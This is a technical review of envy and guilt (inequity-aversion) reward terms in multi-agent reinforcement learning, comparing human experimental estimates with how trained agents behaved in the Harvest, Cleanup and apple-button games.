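In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) made destruction costly, gave both players equal endowments and let them play only once. People still destroyed the other player's money, and did so more often when chance might have destroyed it anyway. Abbink and Herrmann attribute the destruction to a pleasure in being nasty, but concede that some students may have been retaliating in advance for harm they expected. A designer could not reproduce this destruction with an envy term, because both players started with the same amount.

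The pooled evidence does not support the inequality explanation either. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed others' income in about 29% of decisions. They had predicted that people put at a disadvantage by chance or by the experimenter would destroy more often. They did not find this, and in some of their models disadvantaged people destroyed slightly less often. The raw rate was 34% in games with equal endowments and 23% in money-burning games. A fair procedure for assigning incomes, however, lowered the frequency of destruction by about nine percentage points.

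Karakostas and colleagues are wary of interpreting the result of this comparison because the studies differ in so many ways besides inequality. They also left out ultimatum games and experiments with a single round of punishment, which supply much of the evidence for inequity aversion. Disadvantage may still increase destruction in particular settings, but "people destroy when they are behind" is a poor general description.

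### Retaliation or a smaller gap

Defenders of the envy term want above all to reproduce punishment in cooperation games, but researchers disagree about the motive for this behavior too. A free rider has both broken a norm and earned more than the cooperators, so a cooperator who fines one may be retaliating or may be trying to reduce the difference in payoffs.

In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (2005), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher separated these motives by changing the price of punishment. In one condition, each point of punishment cost the punisher as much as it cost the target, so punishing could not narrow the gap in payoffs, whatever the punisher's α. Cooperators still punished defectors, and spent more on punishment than when it could reduce the gap. Falk and colleagues concluded that retaliation was the most important motive behind fairness-driven sanctions.

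They also found punishment that did depend on the payoff gap, but it came from defectors. Defectors spent a considerable amount on punishing cooperators when fines could change relative payoffs, and stopped when fines could not. Since defectors were usually ahead already, this looks more like a taste for being ahead, a negative β, than like envy.

Raihani and McAuliffe reached the opposite conclusion about victims in 2012, in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*. In their game, one player could steal from another, who could then pay to punish the thief. They varied the starting amounts so that a theft of the same size left the thief with less than the victim, the same amount, or more. Victims punished theft only when the thief ended up with more than they had.

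Each experiment rules out a simple version of the other's conclusion. People who cared only about closing gaps would not have punished in the first experiment, and people who cared only about revenge would have punished poor thieves in the second. One way to reconcile the results is that people punish in retaliation, but consider a wrong worth punishing mainly when it leaves the wrongdoer ahead of them. Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009) found that people with a stronger preference for equality in a random-income game were also more willing to punish free riders in a public-goods game. They suggest that a common disposition underlies both, which would explain why the two motives are so hard to separate.

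For a designer, the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because neither result supports an agent that fines a leader who has done nothing wrong. Victims in Raihani and McAuliffe's game were responding to a theft, and cooperators in the other game were responding to a defection. Only the random-income game comes close to supporting such an agent, and its subjects also gave money to others instead of only taking it away.

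### Larger totals and help for the worst-off

People who care about others' payoffs need not care about equality. Charness and Rabin asked subjects to choose between 400 for each player and 400 for themselves with 750 for the other player. About three in ten chose to level down, which cost them nothing, and the rest let the other player get ahead. In another of their games, a subject could keep 200 while the other player got 800, or leave both with nothing. The damage ratio was 4, high enough that anyone with α above 1/3 should prefer destruction, yet none of the subjects chose it. Responders in ultimatum games often do refuse a fifth of the surplus, but there another player chose to make the low offer, whereas in this game the experimenter had set the amounts.

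In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004), Engelmann and Strobel had subjects choose among three ways of dividing money among themselves and two others. The person choosing usually had the middle income and could change it little or not at all. A combination of selfishness, concern for the total payoff and concern for the poorest explained most of the choices. The Fehr–Schmidt model did better than the Bolton–Ockenfels model, but apparently because it often predicted the same choice as concern for the poorest.

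Fehr, Naef and Schmidt objected in 2006 that economics students, who made up much of that sample, value efficiency more than other people do. This objection affects estimates of how common each preference is, but it does not show that people in general want to reduce the payoffs of those who are ahead. A designer who wants agents to act like people has to decide which group of people they should imitate.

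### Estimates of α and β

Fehr and Schmidt inferred the weights from ultimatum games. They used the offers that people refused to infer that 30% of people have α = 0, 30% have α = 0.5, 30% have α = 1 and 10% have α = 4. They used the offers that proposers made to infer that 30% have β = 0, 30% have β = 0.25 and 40% have β = 0.6. They called this a rather crude first test of whether one set of preferences could fit several games.

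In 2011 Blanco, Engelmann and Normann measured both weights for each person, using an ultimatum game for α and a dictator game, in which one player divides the money, for β. The averages were 1.18 for α and 0.47 for β. The same people then played a public-goods game and a prisoner's dilemma. The weights helped predict aggregate behavior but predicted individual behavior less well, so a weight that describes a person in one game may not describe them in another.

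The widest survey, Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), covers 289 estimates from 40 articles. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates, it puts α at 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and β at 0.331 (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396).

The last column of the table gives the break-even damage ratio for two players.

| Source of the estimate | α | β | Harm pays above a damage ratio of |
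|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt, mean of the assumed distribution | 0.85 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, mean | 1.18 | 0.47 | 1.8 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, weighted mean | 0.47 | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| The same survey, strategic games only, unweighted mean | 0.63 | 0.11 | 2.6 |
| The same survey, individual choices only, unweighted mean | 0.12 | 0.31 | 9.3 |

The last two rows bear on the dispute over motive. In a strategic game, such as the ultimatum game, the subject can resent what the other player did, whereas in an individual choice the subject only picks between two allocations. The average α is about five times as high in the games as in individual choices, where the median is −0.07. Nunnari and Pozzi take this as support for the view that α in strategic games captures reciprocity as well as concern for equality. A designer who copies α from ultimatum games also copies some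 retaliation against unfair offers, and the reward function then applies it to anyone who is ahead.

Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that α is at least as large as β is also poorly supported. α was larger in only 57 of the survey's 140 pairs of estimates, and the two weights were essentially uncorrelated. The failures come mainly from individual choices. Guilt (β) is better established in one respect, since 123 of 144 estimates of β were positive, compared with 88 of 145 for α.

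Averages also hide how much people differ. One set of estimates in the survey, from Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, divides the subjects into three types. Two of the types, together 88% of the subjects, have a negative α, so they value the other player's payoff even when they are behind. The remaining 12% have an α of 0.437, enough to make harm worthwhile above a damage ratio of about 3.3. An agent trained with the average over all three types, −0.042, would never pay to level down, although about one subject in eight would. By contrast, every agent trained with the survey's overall mean of 0.467 would pay for harm at a ratio of 4, although many of the people whose estimates went into that mean would not.

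Hughes and colleagues' strongest results used an α of 5, far above all of these averages. That is more than ten times the survey's mean and higher than the 4 that Fehr and Schmidt assigned to only a tenth of the population. Human data may justify including an envy term, but not one this large.

### A guilt weight from happiness ratings

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to replace hand-picked weights with a measured one. They used public data from 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery during brain scans. Sometimes the choice also determined a partner's lottery outcome, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few trials, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah estimated how much a partner's bad outcome lowered participants' happiness when the participant had chosen, then subtracted the same effect when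 the partner had chosen. The difference, 1.118, became the guilt weight. Although the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "neurally grounded," they used only the behavioral records, not the brain images.

The estimate is close to uninformative. Its standard error is 7.39, so a 95% interval runs from about −13 to 16, and the one-sided p-value is 0.44. The data are compatible with a large guilt effect, no effect, or the opposite of guilt. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the result is not significant and treat the number as a starting assumption about the size of the penalty.

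They then trained pairs of agents on a similar lottery task. If an agent chose the lottery, it lost w points for every point its partner's outcome fell below the lottery's expected value. The table shows how often the agents chose the safe option in 1,000 test episodes, next to the human rate.

| Guilt weight w | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 1.118 | 0.459 |
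| People in the original data | 0.484 |

The agents with the calibrated weight came closest to the human rate, and Mehta and Shah conclude that the scale of a human moral signal can usefully constrain the reward. But the safe share rises with w throughout the table because a larger w increases the penalty on the lottery. If the lottery's payoff is equally likely to be h points above or below its expected value, the penalty lowers the agent's reward by wh/2 on average. With h = 15, a typical value in the task, the lottery's expected value must exceed the safe option by 7.5 points at w = 1 and by about 8.4 at w = 1.118. Some weight near these values was bound to match the human rate, and a slightly higher one might have matched it better. Mehta and Shah did not test any higher weight, and they trained each condition with a single random seed, so the difference between 0.398 and 0.459 could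 partly reflect chance in training.

A more basic problem is that the units don't match. The 1.118 measures happiness points per bad outcome, while w measures reward lost per point of the partner's shortfall, and nothing in the method connects the two scales. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would presumably have gambled almost as often as the selfish ones.

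The experiment shows that the size of a guilt penalty can strongly affect how cautious an agent is with a partner's payoff, but not that people's guilt has a weight of 1.118 or that the calibration produced the match. It also doesn't provide a value for β, because the penalty depends on a bad outcome the agent has caused, not on a lead over the partner. The experiment offers no evidence about leveling down, since it has no envy term and neither agent could destroy anything.

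### What a copied weight brings with it

If a designer chooses the survey's mean, α = 0.467, as the most defensible human value, harming the other player will raise an agent's reward in a two-player game with a 1-for-50 fine, where the break-even value is about 0.02. Even the unweighted median of all the estimates, 0.12, is about six times the break-even value. Matching human weights therefore means accepting that agents will destroy others' payoffs when they give up little of their own to do it, as most of Zizzo and Oswald's subjects did.

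Agents given weights estimated from people may well be more willing to harm others than those people are. The human estimates come mostly from decisions about a single final payoff, while a learning agent compares smoothed rewards. With the illustrative smoothing values used earlier, the damage ratio above which harm becomes worthwhile falls from 3.1 to about 1.15. The one-shot formula gives that threshold for α = 6.8, so a weight that is moderate in people acts as an extreme one in the agent.

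People also refrain from destroying others' payoffs for reasons that the weight leaves out. Abbink and Sadrieh's students rarely destroyed money when their partner could see it and retaliate. In the joy-of-destruction and money-burning games that Karakostas and colleagues pooled, destruction was about 13 percentage points more frequent when people played only once. But repetition does not always reduce harm. In vendetta games, where two players take turns stealing at a cost to themselves, people chose to harm the other in 60% of decisions. An agent that faces the same choice thousands of times in training could learn that fines bring retaliation, or it could end up in a feud, and the value of α does not determine which happens.

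A person with a given α also doesn't act on it at every opportunity. More than a third of Zizzo and Oswald's subjects burned nothing, even at prices where quite a small α would have justified burning. Training pushes an agent toward any opportunity that raises its reward, including those a person would overlook or be ashamed to take.

Whether to use human weights therefore depends on what the agents are for. To simulate a human population, a designer should give different agents different weights, including the negative values of α, and compare the agents' behavior with people's in the same repeated game. An accurate model will include some destruction. A designer who wants agents to cooperate has little reason, based on the human data, to include envy at all. The highest damage ratio in the environment is a better guide to how much envy is tolerable.

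The estimates of β are safer to use, because guilt alone never makes it worthwhile to harm someone else, but they also have less benefit. At β = 0.33, an agent that is ahead would not give points away one for one, and in the public-goods game it would contribute only if each point in the pool returned at least 0.67 to every player.

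## What envy-driven agents did in the Harvest and Cleanup games

Human data are at best an indirect guide to how an envy term will affect a trained agent. The direct evidence begins with Hughes and colleagues, who compared selfish agents with agents that had an envy term ("envious agents") or a guilt term ("guilty agents"). They used three small games, in which one agent could affect the other only by pressing a button, and two large ones, Harvest and Cleanup, in which the agents share a resource that they can ruin.

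### A button that only destroys

In the Take apples game, two agents in separate rooms collect apples worth 1 point each. The left room starts with twice as many apples as the right. The right agent can press a button that removes every apple the left agent has not yet collected, so that nobody gets them.

Unlike selfish agents, envious agents learned by trial and error to press the button. This was pure leveling down, because pressing it lowered the richer agent's reward and gained the envious agents nothing from the environment.

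The reward gives the agent little reason to limit the damage. Suppose the left room holds 20 apples and the right room holds 10, with α = 5, β = 0.05 and scores based on final totals. If the agent on the right never presses, it ends 10 behind and scores 10 − 50 = −40. If it presses at once, the left agent gets nothing, 20 of the 30 apples disappear, and the right agent scores 9.5. Waiting until the left agent has eaten 10 apples would make their totals equal and save those 10 apples, but would raise the right agent's score by only half a point, to 10.

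In the other two small games, the richer agent has the button. In Give apples, the left agent again has twice as many apples, and its button adds apples to the right room without changing its own supply. In Dictate apples, all the apples start in the left room, and the button moves all uneaten apples to the right room. Guilty agents pressed the button significantly more often than selfish agents in both games, even though pressing it in Dictate apples could only lower their own payoff.

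The guilty agents closed the gap by helping the poorer agent, while the envious agents closed it by destroying the richer agent's payoff. But the actions available in the games also determined the method. In Take apples, the poorer agent had no action that would have brought it more apples. The result shows that envious agents destroy payoffs when nothing else will close the gap, but not that they prefer destruction to earning more.

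### How one fine pays for many steps

Harvest and Cleanup are longer games, and the agents make their comparisons at every step. At step t, agent i trains on

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0),

where r is the extrinsic reward and e is the smoothed reward, the running total that shrinks by the factor γλ at each step. Every agent can observe the smoothed rewards of all the others.

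The guilt term above follows *Fairness over Equality*. In both the preprint and the conference version of the equation by Hughes and colleagues, the guilt term mistakenly compares agent j with itself, so a designer who copied it literally would get a guilt penalty of zero.

*Fairness over Equality* uses γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, so a smoothed reward loses about 11% of its value per step and half of it in six steps. Suppose there are two agents, and A's smoothed reward would stay 5 points above B's if nobody fired. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, B's envy penalty would be 25 at every step. The table shows what happens if B fires once, which makes B lose 1 point and A lose 50.

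| Steps after the fine | Who leads | B's envy penalty | B's guilt penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | A by 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 0 | B by 44 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | B by 10.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | A by 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 30 | A by 3.5 | 17.3 | 0 |
| 40 | A by 4.5 | 22.6 | 0 |

B loses points to the fee only once, but its envy penalty is still below the old level 40 steps later. The discounted gain totals about 609 points, whereas it would be about 22 if the agents had compared payoffs only once. By the same calculation, one extra apple would be worth about 43 points to B, so a single hit is worth about as much as 14 apples.

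For about the next 20 steps, B does not envy A, so it has no reason to fire at A again. But if A is envious too, it has a strong reason to fire back, because it is now 44 points behind and its envy penalty is 220 in the first step alone.

### The two large games

Hughes and colleagues trained five agents at a time with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a standard algorithm that learns both a policy and an estimate of future reward. Each agent learned separately, using its own 15-by-15 view of the map. Apples were again worth 1 point, and the beam carried the same penalties as in the example, except that a miss had no penalty.

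In Harvest, the chance that an apple regrows at each step is 0.05 with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none, so agents that strip a patch lose it for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. In Cleanup, each episode starts with too much waste in the river for apples to grow, so no agent can eat until at least one cleans the river.

To confirm that both games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or defect and compared their payoffs. They then searched over the two weights and settled on α = 5 and β = 0.05.

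### Harvest: restraint, paid for in fines

Selfish agents ate too fast for the apples to last. Five guilty agents did slightly better on all three measures: the group's total reward, the number of apples eaten, and sustainability, which is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. Hughes and colleagues think guilt helped so little because it depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly, so it gives a noisy signal about restraint.

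Envy helped much more, and one envious agent in a group of five was enough. It fined agents that overharvested, so the four selfish agents changed their behavior and the group left enough apples to regrow. This is the best reported result for the envy term.

Hughes and colleagues call the cooperation "grossly inefficient", because the group lost to fines much of what it gained in apples. Each hit takes 51 points out of the total, so it has to save 51 apples to make up for the loss. In the version of Harvest that Mohamed and colleagues used, seven selfish agents earned 211 points per episode, and the most productive group of any kind earned 744. Eleven hits per episode would cancel that difference.

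Even after the fines, the envious groups in the original experiment earned more total reward than the selfish ones. A designer who cared only about that total would therefore have been right to include envy in that game, with those weights.

### Cleanup: envy does not clean the river

Envy brought no such benefit in Cleanup. Fining a free rider discourages free riding without making cleaning more attractive, and the apples don't grow until an agent learns to clean. Punishment might push agents to try new behavior, but it doesn't direct them toward cleaning the river.

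Guilt did help in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the group earned a large total. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt fastest by cleaning, because that produces apples for the others to eat. But guilty agents are easy to exploit, so most of the group had to be guilty for this to work, whereas in Harvest a single envious agent could impose restraint on everyone else.

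### Delaying the signal

Hughes and colleagues also tested why the penalties helped. In an intertemporal dilemma, defecting brings an immediate reward but does its damage later, so a learning agent has trouble connecting the two. They suspected that inequity aversion helps by penalizing defection early, because the gap in rewards opens while the defector is still eating. If so, the benefit should disappear when the penalty is delayed.

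They therefore delivered the intrinsic reward after a delay. Guilt then stopped helping in Cleanup, and envy stopped producing effective policing in Harvest.

This is good evidence that the timing of the penalty matters, but weaker evidence that the envious agent was punishing overharvesting specifically. A delay also separates B's shot from the reduction in penalty it brings, which would make it harder for B to learn to fire at anyone. The experiment would probably have come out the same way if B had been firing at whoever was ahead, for whatever reason.

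### Who gets hit

The defense of envy in Harvest depends on fines hitting the agents that overharvest. Hughes and colleagues give a short mathematical argument for it in their appendix, where they swap the letters for the two weights so that β stands for envy.

In the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, with d larger than c. If a share p of a large group cooperates, the average payoff exceeds a cooperator's payoff by (d − c)(1 − p). This gap hurts cooperators through envy, and it hurts defectors through the fines that envious cooperators fire at them. With k as the size of each effect, the payoffs become

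- for a cooperator, c − k_C(d − c)(1 − p)
- for a defector, d − k_D(d − c)(1 − p)

An agent does better by cooperating when (k_D − k_C)(1 − p) is greater than 1. If k_D exceeds k_C by 4, for example, agents gain by switching to cooperation until three-quarters of the group cooperates. Hughes and colleagues require only that k_D be larger than k_C, which isn't quite enough, because an agent does better by defecting at every p unless the difference is more than 1.

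The argument depends on k_D being much larger than k_C. If fines fell equally on cooperators and defectors, they would cancel out and defectors would stay ahead. Hughes and colleagues assume that fines fall mostly on defectors. They couldn't derive this from the reward alone, which includes every agent's income but has no term for conduct. They give two reasons to expect it anyway.

One explanation is that avoiding the agent with the beam may itself amount to cooperation. In Harvest, an agent that keeps its distance leaves apples uneaten, and the apples regrow. This is a plausible account of why firing leads to restraint, and it may explain much of the result. But it doesn't explain why defectors in particular get hit, since agents would learn to keep away from contested apples even if the shots hit careful and careless harvesters alike. It also fails in a game like Cleanup, where an agent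 that runs away has not cleaned anything.

The other reason is that agents that fire avoid hitting others that might fire back. This protects agents that retaliate, whether or not they conserve apples, so a cooperator that doesn't retaliate gets no protection. It also doesn't apply to the most impressive result, with one envious agent among four selfish ones, because only the envious agent's reward made firing back worthwhile in itself. With five envious agents, retaliation is a real threat, but feuds are also a risk, because every hit leaves the target far behind and gives it a large envy penalty.

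A simpler argument supports their case better than either of these. When all agents are alike, the usual way to get ahead in Harvest is to eat many apples quickly, which is also how patches die, so income is a rough indicator of conduct. The regrowth rule shows how rough. An agent that eats five apples in a row from a dense patch may do no lasting harm, because regrowth does not slow down until fewer than three apples remain nearby. Its smoothed reward rises to about 4. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for the rest of the episode, and its smoothed reward rises by 1. *Fairness over Equality* defines cooperation in Harvest as not collecting apples where few are left, so by that definition the first agent cooperated and the second defected. An envious agent that starts level with both incurs about four times as large an envy penalty from the cooperator as from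 the defector.

The match between income and conduct gets worse when some agents earn more than others for the same behavior.

### A deterrent, or destruction that deters

One possible reading of the Harvest result is that the fines work as a deterrent. Agents that take too much are fined and learn to hold back, and the losses from fines are necessary to keep the commons from collapsing. The gain in total reward supports this reading. So does the fact that four selfish agents became more restrained when the only change was the addition of a fifth agent that fined them.

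On the second reading, the envious agent destroys other agents' leads, and their restraint is a side effect of being near it. The Take apples game is the best evidence for this. The left agent in that game has done nothing wrong and has no behavior left to correct once its apples are gone, yet envious agents still pressed the button. The reward in Harvest has the same envy term, so there is no reason to think the motive differs there.

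The continuing fines are harder to interpret. In Fehr and Schmidt's equilibrium, the threat of punishment is enough and nobody has to carry it out, but the Harvest groups kept losing large amounts to fines. Learning agents sometimes try random actions, so some may have kept overharvesting and been fined for it. Or the envious agent may have kept fining whoever was ahead, including agents that had learned not to overharvest. Hughes and colleagues report total reward, equality, sustainability and cleaning, but none of these measures separates fines on agents that had just overharvested from fines on agents that had not, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

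The second reading seems to explain the motive better, because it follows from the reward and fits the button game. The first describes what the motive achieved in one game. The difference matters to a designer who wants to use the reward elsewhere. Fines that respond to conduct should become rare once everyone behaves well, but fines that respond to income will continue as long as anyone is ahead. They will do some good only where agents can avoid them by holding back.

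### What later studies found in Harvest

Several later papers train inequity-averse agents as a baseline, an established method to compare with a new one. Besides *Fairness over Equality* and the paper by Mohamed and colleagues, these include *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022), which was prepared for a 2022 conference but appeared online in 2026. Researchers have an interest in beating the baseline, so a poor baseline score deserves some caution. The table compares inequity-averse agents with selfish ones.

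| Study | Agents | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fairness over Equality* | 10 | Better than selfish agents | No runs |
| Mohamed and colleagues | 7 in Harvest, 5 in Cleanup | −1,935 against 211 per episode | 964 against 248 per episode |
| Kim and Sycara | 4 | Both did poorly | Both failed to learn |
| Wei and colleagues | 2 | 0.43 against 0.49 per step | 0.14 against 0.12 per step |

Only *Fairness over Equality* found a benefit in Harvest. Its agents were identical in these runs and had α = 3 and β = 0.05, so envy again had by far the larger weight. But its beam removes the target from the game for 25 steps rather than taking points from it. By the time the target returns, its smoothed reward has faded to about 6% of what it was, so the shot still relieves the shooter's envy. The shot also leaves one fewer agent eating apples, so firing in this version can protect the stock without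 deterring anyone.

Mohamed and colleagues kept the original beam and got a far worse result. Their seven inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935 points per episode. Only fines can push the total below zero, and the researchers conclude that the agents were "firing at one another".

The individual runs seem to have differed sharply from the average. Across eight runs, the 95% interval is plus or minus 4,576, the width that results when one run accounts for practically the whole loss and the other seven end near zero. The bad run must then have ended at around −15,500 points, which takes about 300 hits in 1,000 steps. In the other seven, the agents seem to have harvested almost nothing. Nash welfare, a geometric mean that here counts losses as zero, also fits this pattern, at 0.2 for these agents and 30.1 for selfish ones. Mohamed and colleagues describe both outcomes, writing that the agents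 either almost stop harvesting or fire at one another.

Both outcomes are failures, but only the firing is leveling down. When nobody eats any apples, there are no gaps between the agents' rewards, so they incur no envy or guilt penalty despite getting nothing.

The worst outcome is rare enough that it may not appear during tuning. Mohamed and colleagues chose the weights by comparing three training runs per setting, and they penalized settings whose results varied a lot. If a feud breaks out in one run in eight, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of the three runs will have one.

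Envy may not be the whole explanation. With nine agents, the inequity-averse group fell to −12,818, but a group with a purely benevolent reward, which adds the others' rewards to an agent's own, also fell, to −2,268. A benevolent agent has no motive to fire, so training must sometimes go wrong in this game for other reasons. In another variant, the agents estimated one another's rewards, looked ahead to future rewards, and had a lower envy weight. Seven of these agents kept harvesting and earned 271 points. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the lack of firing to the lower envy weight, but the variant also differed in the other two ways.

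Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents with the original beam. Early in training in Cleanup, the agents acted at random and fired often enough to make the total reward negative. All the groups then quickly learned not to fire, including the inequity-averse ones, even though a calculation from the weights suggests that those agents would gain from harming each other. This may be because two envious agents can each punish the other for firing. The way the agents compared rewards may also have mattered. Wei and colleagues describe them as comparing rewards at the previous time step, which would give a fine much less time to relieve envy.

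Although their inequity-averse pair used the beam with restraint in Harvest, it earned only 0.43 points per step, compared with 0.49 for the selfish pair and 0.72 for their own method, which combines concern for the other's reward with a preference for equality. The inequity-averse agents had eaten nearly all the apples by the end of the episode. Each method was run only once, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.49 means little.

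Kim and Sycara's agents differ most from the original ones. Their formula compares the agents' rewards directly, with no smoothing, so an agent that eats an apple is ahead for one step and then level again. They also mention no beam in either game, so their agents' low scores are not evidence of harm. In Harvest, their agents reached the most equal outcome of any method, with a Gini coefficient of 0.087 (zero means perfect equality), compared with 0.136 for selfish agents. The agents still earned little, so they succeeded only on equality, one of the two things the inequity-averse reward counts.

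Because these studies differ in the beam, the learning algorithm, the size of the group and the smoothing, together they don't cleanly test the 2018 result. None of them repeated the experiment with one envious agent among selfish ones, so the strongest evidence that envy can protect a shared resource still comes from a single study.

### What later studies found in Cleanup

The results for Cleanup are more consistent, and they favor guilt. Mohamed and colleagues found that inequity-averse agents earned 964 points in groups of five, against 248 for selfish agents, and 820 against 373 in groups of three. In groups of seven the advantage nearly disappeared, at 345 against 313, and the results varied widely between runs. For the groups of three and seven, their search over the weights selected an envy weight of exactly zero and a guilt weight of 0.03. The search could have included envy, but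 it found better results without it, in agreement with Hughes and colleagues' earlier findings.

Wei and colleagues saw a much smaller benefit with two agents, in a harder version where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Inequity-averse pairs earned 0.14 points per step and selfish pairs 0.12. Both agents cleaned in two of ten inequity-averse runs and in none of the selfish ones. The inequity-averse pairs divided the apples more equally, but Wei and colleagues attribute this mainly to the free rider leaving some apples for the cleaner, not to more cleaning.

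Smoothing lowers the guilt weight, β, at which a leading agent does better by giving up payoff. Without smoothing, the two-player thresholds for a single payoff are 1/2 for giving it away and 1 for throwing it away, both far above a guilt weight of 0.03. With smoothing at γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, each apple that a leading agent eats adds to its guilt for many steps, which subtracts about 8.5β in total from its discounted reward. In a pair, the leader then prefers to give an apple away once β is above about 0.06, which may be why guilty agents pressed the button in Dictate apples. Above about 0.12, it does better to leave an apple uneaten even if nobody else gets it.

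When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents a strong guilt weight in Cleanup, the agents stopped eating and harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs. They explain that smoothed rewards count only past apples, so an agent that has just eaten seems much richer than a cleaner that will soon have apples of its own. A guilt term never rewards an agent for attacking another, but a weight that would be modest in a person can leave the whole group with nothing.

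## When agents are unequal by design

In Harvest, fines from an envious agent can do some good when agents are identical, because the one that gets ahead has usually done so by eating too fast. When agents differ, one may be ahead only because its apples are worth more or it starts in a better place. The poorer agent then has a lasting reason to harm the richer one, even if the richer one behaves well.

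### A gap that good behavior does not close

*Fairness over Equality*, by Demir, Aydın and colleagues, gives five of ten harvesters 1.5 points per apple and the other five 0.5, with an envy weight of 3. If all ten agents eat at the same rate, however slow, a low-reward agent's envy penalty averages at least 30 times what the agent earns from apples.

To catch up, a low-reward agent would have to eat three apples for every one that a high-reward agent eats. Deterrence doesn't help, because a high-reward agent that learns to eat as sparingly as the others still earns more. To avoid their envy, it would have to eat only a third as many apples as they do, which would lower the total reward. If one agent of each type splits four apples equally, they earn 4 points in total, but only 3 if they split the apples so that both earn the same.

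Cooperation can itself create a payoff gap. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) describes a donation game in which players can each give the other a benefit at a cost to themselves, and these costs and benefits differ between players. Suppose X gives up 1 to give Y 5, and Y gives up 1 to give X 3. If both donate, X ends with 2 and Y with 4, so X has less despite giving the larger benefit. An envious X then has a reason to stop donating, even though Y is cooperating fully. The paper distinguishes equality in this game from fairness, which it describes as proportional sharing that accounts for the players' different costs and benefits.

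People also cooperate less when a dilemma has unequal payoffs, according to experiments that Demir and colleagues review. In several of these experiments, disadvantaged players defected more, but Lopez and colleagues (2022) found that high-reward players were less likely to cooperate.

### Social value orientation

The main alternative to inequity aversion has the same weakness. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took the idea of social value orientation (SVO) from social psychology, where it describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between self and others. They express the division as an angle,

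θ = atan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and train each agent on

U = r − w · |θ_target − θ|,

where r is the extrinsic reward and w is a weight. The angle uses smoothed rewards. With nonnegative rewards, it is 0° when the others get nothing, 90° when the agent itself gets nothing, and 45° when the agent gets exactly the others' average. A designer who wants equality therefore sets the target to 45°.

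The table applies this to agents A and B from the apple example, where A starts with 10 apples and B with 4. The last column shows a different reward that is also called SVO.

| What happens | B's payoff | A's payoff | B's angle | Distance from 45° | Weighted sum at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 10 | 68.2° | 23.2° | 9.9 |
| B picks six more apples | 10 | 10 | 45° | 0° | 14.1 |
| B destroys six of A's apples | 4 | 4 | 45° | 0° | 5.7 |
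| Fines leave both agents in debt | −4 | −4 | 45° | 0° | −5.7 |

Destroying A's apples removes the penalty as completely as picking more apples does. The angle depends only on the ratio of the payoffs, so one apple each gives the same penalty as a hundred each. Two agents also meet the target if they fine each other until they are equally in debt.

The weighted sum does not have this problem. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) defines SVO as cos θ times the player's own cost plus sin θ times the other's, and Mohamed and colleagues use the same form with rewards. At 45° both payoffs have equal positive weight, so B's score falls if it destroys either agent's payoff. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), by contrast, describes McKee and colleagues' version as a penalty on the divergence between the target angle and the realized one. The meaning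 of a claim that "SVO at 45°" is safe or unsafe therefore depends on which formula it refers to.

The two versions also differ at 0°, where the weighted sum ignores the other player. In the penalty version, an agent reaches the target only when the others have nothing, so with any positive w it gains from their losses even when it is ahead. McKee and colleagues call agents with this target individualistic, but the penalty makes them competitive.

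The angle penalty does restrain harm in one way that an envy term doesn't. It cannot exceed 45° times w when the target is 45° and rewards are nonnegative, and it barely responds when the gap is very large. If A had 100 apples instead of 10, destroying six of them would move B's angle by only 0.15°. For small amounts of harm between two agents, with x as B's payoff and y as A's larger one, a single comparison makes harm worthwhile when

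d/c > y/x + (x² + y²)/(wx),

where w is the penalty per radian. Unlike the price of harm under inequity aversion, this one depends on how rich the agents are. If both payoffs fall by half, so does the second term, and harm pays at a lower damage ratio.

The break-even damage ratio depends heavily on whether the formula measures angles in radians or degrees, and neither McKee and colleagues nor Demir and colleagues state the unit in their equations. At x = 4, y = 10 and w = 0.2 (the weight McKee and colleagues chose for their version of Harvest), the ratio is about 148 in radians and about 5 in degrees.

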